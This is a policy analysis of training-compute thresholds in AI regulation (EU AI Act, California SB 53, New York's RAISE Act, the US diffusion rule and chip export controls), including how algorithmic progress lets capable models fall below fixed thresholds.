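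BIS's September 2024 proposal raised the network figure from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and specified that the cluster's speed should be counted "without sparsity", as BIS had done for chips in 2022. It still made no adjustment for bit length.

### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which put it in the class of models with systemic risk. At the rates used above, 3,250 H100s would take 90 days to perform 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3's main training stage used a little over a third as many.

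Meeting the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users and its abilities, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

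The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use another compute figure, 10^23 operations, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangerous capabilities, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

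These duties began on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have gone further than the federal order. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and versions of those models modified with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations at a cost of over $10 million. Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. They would have had to hire outside auditors every year, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing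 critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but relies mostly on disclosure. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows penalties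 of up to $1 million per violation. It took effect in January 2026.

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047, with the same combined threshold of both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it into line with SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. The amended law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

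| Measure | Training-compute trigger | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Reports to Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Duties since August 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Over 10^26, with a cost over $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
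| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published frameworks and reports | In effect since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Over 10^26, with revenue above $500 million | Published frameworks, incident reports | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration combined the two kinds of limit in one regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world and, for the first time, a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. BIS reasoned that a country could get such a model by building a large cluster to train one or by obtaining the weights of a finished one. It worried even more about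 stolen weights than about diverted chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

For chips, the rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally keep buying without a licence if the buyer certified that it met certain conditions. Nothing changed for China and other arms-embargoed countries. Every other country got an allocation for the years 2025 to 2027, measured in TPP.

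CSIS converted the allocations into H100 equivalents. Each country in the middle group could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027, or about 790 million TPP. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed only a notice to BIS and did not count towards the country's limit. A company in the middle group that met strict security requirements could build up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. American cloud companies that wanted a general authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group.

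CSIS argued that the allocations would shrink as chips improved, since 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Because BIS had set the limit in TPP, each allocation would cover fewer chips but the same amount of computing power. Each country's share would still shrink relative to developers in the United States, who faced no limit.

A new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Unlike the thresholds in the order and the state laws, this one could rise automatically because, according to an article in the National Law Review, the entry excluded any model trained with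 fewer operations than the most advanced model whose weights were public. If someone published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer need a licence.

BIS exempted all published weights, in line with its general practice for public information. CSIS saw a perverse incentive in this exemption, because a developer in the middle group that trained a powerful model on American chips could escape the control on its weights by publishing them.

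The chip and model controls also supported each other, with BIS using the training-compute threshold for models to limit how buyers could use their chips. To buy chips under the exception for close allies, a company had to certify that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by 4E091.

The allocations limited only how fast a country could train models. BIS said they would let countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". But a full allocation of 49,901 H100s, running together at 40 per cent of their peak, would pass 10^26 operations in about 59 days. In practice, many buyers would have shared each country's allocation, and few would have assembled all of it in one cluster. The notification exception left a wider margin, since the 1,700 H100s it allowed would need almost five years to reach the same total.

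Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to what it saw as burdensome requirements and damage to relations with dozens of countries "downgraded" to second-tier status.

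The rule formally remained in effect for more than a year after that announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May 2026, found that it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the announcement counted as a rule, because it suspended everyone's obligations, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that BIS has now repealed the diffusion rule. That fits Morrison Foerster's account of the November 2026 rule on remote access, which restored the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries. No American export control now appears to depend on training compute.

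### The evidence that the chip controls led to the thresholds

The 2022 chip rule came first, so it could have influenced the later thresholds on training compute. Biden signed the executive order one year and 23 days after BIS released the rule, and the EU duties began two years and almost ten months after the release.

Several of the same people worked on both policies, or on the research behind them. Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan were researchers at CSET before they joined the Biden administration. *AI Chips*, published by Khan and Alexander Mann in 2020, argued that advanced AI depends on specialised chips and that the United States and its allies control their supply. Buchanan's *The AI Triad*, from the same year, described AI as the product of algorithms, data and computing power, and discussed export controls as a way to influence computing power. Khan later worked on technology at the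 National Security Council and then advised the Commerce Secretary. Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI when Biden signed the order.

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, also worked in the Biden White House before becoming head of the research organisation RAND in 2022. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements.

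Researchers outside government were developing a general case for regulating AI through computing power. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made it most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. They argued that governments can detect large amounts of computing power, measure it and deny it to particular users, and that very few companies produce the chips. They treated export controls and reporting thresholds as two uses of the same policy tool. The paper shows that specialists saw a connection between the two, but it cannot have caused that connection because it came out in February 2024, after both the chip rules and the order.

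The October 2023 chip rule provides more direct evidence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it only 13 days before Biden signed the order. In the rule, BIS repeatedly described its target as "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", close to the term the order would define. BIS also asked the public how to deal with cloud customers who develop such models, and suggested identifying them by "thresholds of parameter count, training compute, and/or training data". The order then told Commerce to write rules for cloud providers based on training compute. Officials were evidently discussing the two documents at the same time, or at least drawing on the same discussions.

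This evidence ties the order much more closely to the second chip rule than to the first. The 2022 rule contains no figure for total training compute, and Kendler said at the time that its limits did not depend on a definition of AI. By October 2023, BIS was describing its chip limits in terms of the models someone could train with the chips. That change could equally have come from the first year's experience with the A800 and H800 or from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than eight weeks after the 2022 rule and which made large language models a political subject.

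### The evidence for separate origins

The two policies have almost opposite aims. BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips above its limits, whereas the order, the AI Act and the state laws let developers exceed the threshold but require those who do to test, report or take precautions. Most of the companies these later rules affect are American, and in 2022 the US government was trying to protect those companies' lead.

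The rules also rest on different legal powers. BIS issued the chip rules under the Export Control Reform Act. For reports on models and clusters, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president authority over industry for national defence. For cloud customers, it relied on emergency economic powers and built on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers. Under that earlier order, Commerce was already supposed to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers 21 months before the first chip rule. The EU passed its Act as a law for its internal market, and the states used their ordinary power to legislate.

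OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) added up the operations used to train well-known AI systems and found that the largest totals had been doubling every few months. In 2020 another group at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, found that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computation. This research gave lawmakers a reason to treat total training compute as a sign of capability. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold that a legal definition might use. The order adopted the same number three months later, so the paper is a more likely source for it than the chip rules.

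The EU case is more mixed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before the chip rule, with no threshold for training compute. Lawmakers turned to general-purpose models as these spread, and negotiators agreed on the 10^25 figure in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden's order. Their threshold was ten times lower than the order's and carried different duties. But the Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", followed by a technical explanation that matches the one in the order's Federal Register text almost word for word. The drafters clearly consulted the American order, at least for the definitions.

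The same kind of comparison links the order to California's bills. SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster repeated the order's unusual phrase "transitively connected by data center networking" and its figures of 100 gigabits per second and 10^20 operations per second. SB 53 dropped the cluster definition but kept the threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and New York then borrowed heavily from SB 53. No comparable borrowing connects any of these training-compute measures to 3A090, whose criteria of bit length, transfer rate and density appear in none of them.

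The two policies therefore seem to have a common origin, rather than one having led to the other. Both grew out of the view that computing power is the part of AI that a government can most easily measure and control, and some of the same people acted on that view in both cases. The chip rule probably helped, because it gave the Commerce Department staff who understood AI hardware and showed that a government could write a measure of computing power into law. But researchers had already proposed a threshold on training compute for their own reasons, and the order might well have contained one even if BIS had never restricted chips.

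The diffusion rule is the exception. BIS called its limits on large clusters "a logical extension" of its previous controls and began its account of them with October 2022. The rule used the same control list, legal authority and TPP measure as the chip rules, and added the 10^26 threshold.

That approach has since ended. BIS suggested training compute as a test for cloud customers in 2023, but its November 2026 rule on remote access uses the limit of 12 million TPP instead. A Chinese company renting just under that amount would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, which have always been based on speed.

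## Whether training-compute thresholds have the same weakness

A developer can stay below a training-compute threshold, much as Nvidia stayed below 600 gigabytes per second, but it usually has less to gain, and there is no public evidence that any developer has sized a model for this reason. Uncertainty about which operations count causes more practical trouble, as it did with chips. The most serious problem is that as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so powerful models end up below a fixed threshold even when nobody is trying to avoid it.

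### Training just below the line

To stay within the 2022 limits, Nvidia lowered its chips' link speed and kept their arithmetic speed. To stay below a training-compute threshold, a developer would have to use fewer operations in training and keep the model's capability, which also depends on the training data, the training method and the computation used when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating models in use, lists four techniques for reducing training compute this way that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra computation at run time. Developers also use all four to save money, so using one is not a sign that a developer is avoiding a threshold.

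A rough calculation shows how much capability a model loses by staying below a threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Multiplying a model's training compute by some factor raised its capability by about 0.168 times the natural logarithm of that factor, so halving the compute lowers capability by about 0.12 units, or two and a half months of progress at the best models' rate.

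| Planned training compute | Cut needed to reach 10^26 | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10^26 | 5% | 5 days |
| 2 × 10^26 | 50% | 2.5 months |
| 10^27 | 90% | 8 months |

The 0.168 figure is an average from three families of Meta's Llama models, so the delays are only approximate. Developers slightly above a threshold can get under it with almost no delay, while those far above it would fall most of a year behind their competitors. The 2022 chip limits followed the same pattern, requiring only a small cut in the A100's arithmetic speed but a very large one in the H100's.

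Developers also gain much less by staying below a compute threshold than chipmakers did by staying below the 2022 limits. A chip above those limits lost the Chinese market, but a model trained with more than 10^26 operations can still be sold in California if its developer publishes the required documents and reports serious incidents. By the earlier estimate, training such a model would cost about $140 million, and few companies would weaken a product that expensive to avoid paperwork. Developers have more reason to stay below the European Union's threshold of 10^25, because the duties above it include testing and risk reduction and a training run of that size costs about $14 million.

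Avoidance would be hard to detect from outside. Nvidia had to publish the A800's link speed to sell the chip, but developers rarely disclose training compute. In a LessWrong discussion (*backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations. He lowered the estimate after Anthropic released new information in December 2026. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

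Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on 4 December that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. He attributed a large part of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Anthropic is unlikely to have limited its compute to avoid the threshold, since it proposed in June that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its present level.

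DeepSeek-V3 is also a poor example of avoidance. Its main training stage used a little over a third of the compute set as the EU threshold, but the company had limited access to chips and would have had reason to use less compute even without any law.

### Which operations count

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, warned that the rules setting training-compute thresholds left out details developers need to report consistently. She linked this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target. BIS had the same problem in 2022, when it counted operations without defining what an operation was.

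The compute counted towards a model's training can vary widely if the model is trained on text written by another model. Suppose a developer uses a large model, with 300 billion parameters in use for each token, to write 10 trillion tokens, and then trains a smaller model of 100 billion parameters on that text. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token and writing takes two, so each step takes 6 × 10^24 operations. If the large model's own training took 2 × 10^25 operations, the total is 6 × 10^24 when only the smaller model's training counts, 1.2 × 10^25 when the writing is included, and 3.2 × 10^25 when the large model's training is included too.

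| What the developer counts | Operations | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Writing the text as well | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training the large model as well | 3.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

An explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation toward training compute, which rules out the lowest figure. It does not specify whether the large model's training also counts. California's SB 53, which also counts training after the original run, does not mention synthetic data.

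Training a model on a larger model's output is a form of distillation. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, notes that a distilled model could be nearly as capable as the larger one while using fewer than 10^25 operations in training. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, dealt with this by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million.

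Fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If a company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts only its own computation, it will almost never reach a threshold. If it must also count the original developer's, a small firm could take on a large developer's duties by making a minor change. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

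Nobody has found a good way to count the computation a model uses after release. A model may give better answers if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. The gain has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times its normal run-time computation. A threshold that included run-time computation would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer can't know when training it. *Beyond Training* found that all the existing rules it compared count training compute, and none imposes duties based on run-time computation.

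### How better methods lower the effective threshold

Ho and colleagues also estimated how quickly the computation needed to reach a given capability falls. Their central estimate is sixfold per year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The two-year figure is below the EU threshold as well as the American ones.

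*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of advanced AI, cites other estimates ranging from three to sixty times per year. The next table applies several rates to a capability that first took 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues found the ninefold rate for the models with the most efficient methods.

| Yearly reduction | Operations after one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
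|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times for their main estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the effect of extra compute, which they could measure only in the three Llama families. One family implied a fourfold yearly reduction and another a twentyfold one. They also assumed that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs, and they excluded distilled models. Distillation can further reduce the compute needed to train a capable model, at least for a developer that doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher model.

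Anthropic's disclosure shows that the drift has already affected a law in force. SB 53 requires a report for each new model above 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold. According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, so a stricter reading of what counts would not make the requirement apply to these models.

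Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53, which applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold. Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's wording is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded 10^26. A developer that never built such a model would have no duties under the law, even if its models were as capable as the Claude models below the threshold.

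The drift may be speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predicted unseen material from the company's own code. A lower score means better predictions, and since about February 2026 the score has fallen seven times as fast as in the previous four years. The figures give each model's release date but not its training compute, so they don't show how much of the faster fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

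If the trend continued for long enough, no threshold would be enforceable at any level. *The Closing Window* describes an end point at which a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An RTX 4090 running for a year at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak performs about 4 × 10^21 operations. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, then five to six years from now the card could do within a year what takes 10^26 operations today. That rate is based on only a few years of data and may not hold that long, and the card might not have enough memory. But repeatedly lowering a threshold will eventually bring in ordinary computers, whose owners a government can't realistically monitor.

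### Why chip limits drift the other way

Technical progress makes a fixed chip limit cover more products, which is why the government kept raising its limits on computer speed in the 1990s. With training thresholds, better methods let developers reach a given capability with compute below the threshold, while cheaper chips and larger budgets push more training runs above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. These projections will prove too high if other companies also get most of their improvement from better methods.

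Because of these two pressures, a fixed threshold may cover dozens of models that are well behind the frontier while missing an efficient one that is close to it. How to adjust the threshold depends on its purpose. A government that wants to watch only the leading developers has to raise it as their training runs grow. If the government is concerned about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it has to lower the threshold as models need less training compute to gain that ability.

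### Compute as a first filter

Hooker objected more broadly that computation is a poor guide to risk. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers had a weak record of predicting which abilities would appear at a given scale. When she wrote, no model in use met the American threshold, although existing models were causing harm through false information, bias and leaks of private data.

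Hooker's main evidence was that small models often beat much larger ones on a public leaderboard. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the six-operations rule, Llama took 7 × 10^23 operations to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24. This still supports her argument, because the better model used about a fifth of the compute. But other comparisons by size can mislead. Llama 3 8B took more operations to train than BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters, because BLOOM's developers trained it on far less text.

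Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had made the case for thresholds two months earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can estimate it before training, and that outsiders can verify it. They proposed using it first to pick out the models that deserve closer study. Tests of what a model can do would then help decide which precautions it needs. They called it "misguided" to debate whether capability thresholds were better, because the two kinds of threshold serve different purposes.

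Hooker's evidence is a weaker objection to using a threshold as a filter than to using it as a final judgement. A filter can tolerate false alarms, since closer study will clear the harmless models, but it fails if it misses dangerous ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued from the observation that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that argument for the 10^26 threshold, because some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below it.

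McCandlish still considers compute important for AI research and development, 自由時報 reported, and a developer with good methods gets a better model by also using more compute. A lower threshold could cover the models that the 10^26 threshold now misses, but more companies would have to comply. The investor David Sacks made that objection in October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25, would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

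### Powers to revise, and other tests

The EU has the most flexible arrangement. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and it presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. Developers who stay just below 10^25 therefore can't be sure of avoiding the duties, much as Nvidia couldn't rely on the published chip limits after Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's warning in 2023. However, someone has to notice a model below the threshold before the Commission can designate it, because the presumption that triggers automatic notification doesn't apply to such models.

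From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six between reviews.

Revenue tests avoid some of these problems, since a company's sales don't fall when it trains more efficiently. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggests covering developers with annual revenue of about $100 million, or with research or capital spending of about $1 billion, and reviewing the figures periodically. But a revenue test can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells little. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply their heavier duties only to companies that exceed a revenue threshold and have a model above 10^26 operations. As with the 2022 chip test, staying below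 either figure is enough to avoid them. A law that required only one of the two would cover a rich developer with efficient methods, but it would also cover large companies whose models pose little risk, unless it added some test of capability.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with the power to act on them. But a developer can't test a model before training it, and weak tests can miss an ability that users later find. A law still needs a way to decide who must run the tests, and Heim and Koessler proposed using training compute for that.

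They also saw promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in method. At a sixfold yearly gain, 10^25 operations today would count as 3.6 × 10^26 by the standards of two years ago. But nobody knows the rate of improvement well, and developers keep many of their best methods secret. Ho and colleagues' estimate ranges from 1 to 50 times a year, which would change the result by a factor of 2,500 over two years. Hooker suggested instead that a threshold move automatically to a set percentile of each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. A percentile follows the frontier without an estimate of efficiency, but once models trained with less compute gain a dangerous ability, it no longer catches every model that has it.

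In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would wait at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Loss reflects better methods as well as extra computation, so it avoids much of the drift. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company held at a loss limit would therefore have a reason to do more reinforcement learning,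 as Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory when BIS limited its arithmetic.
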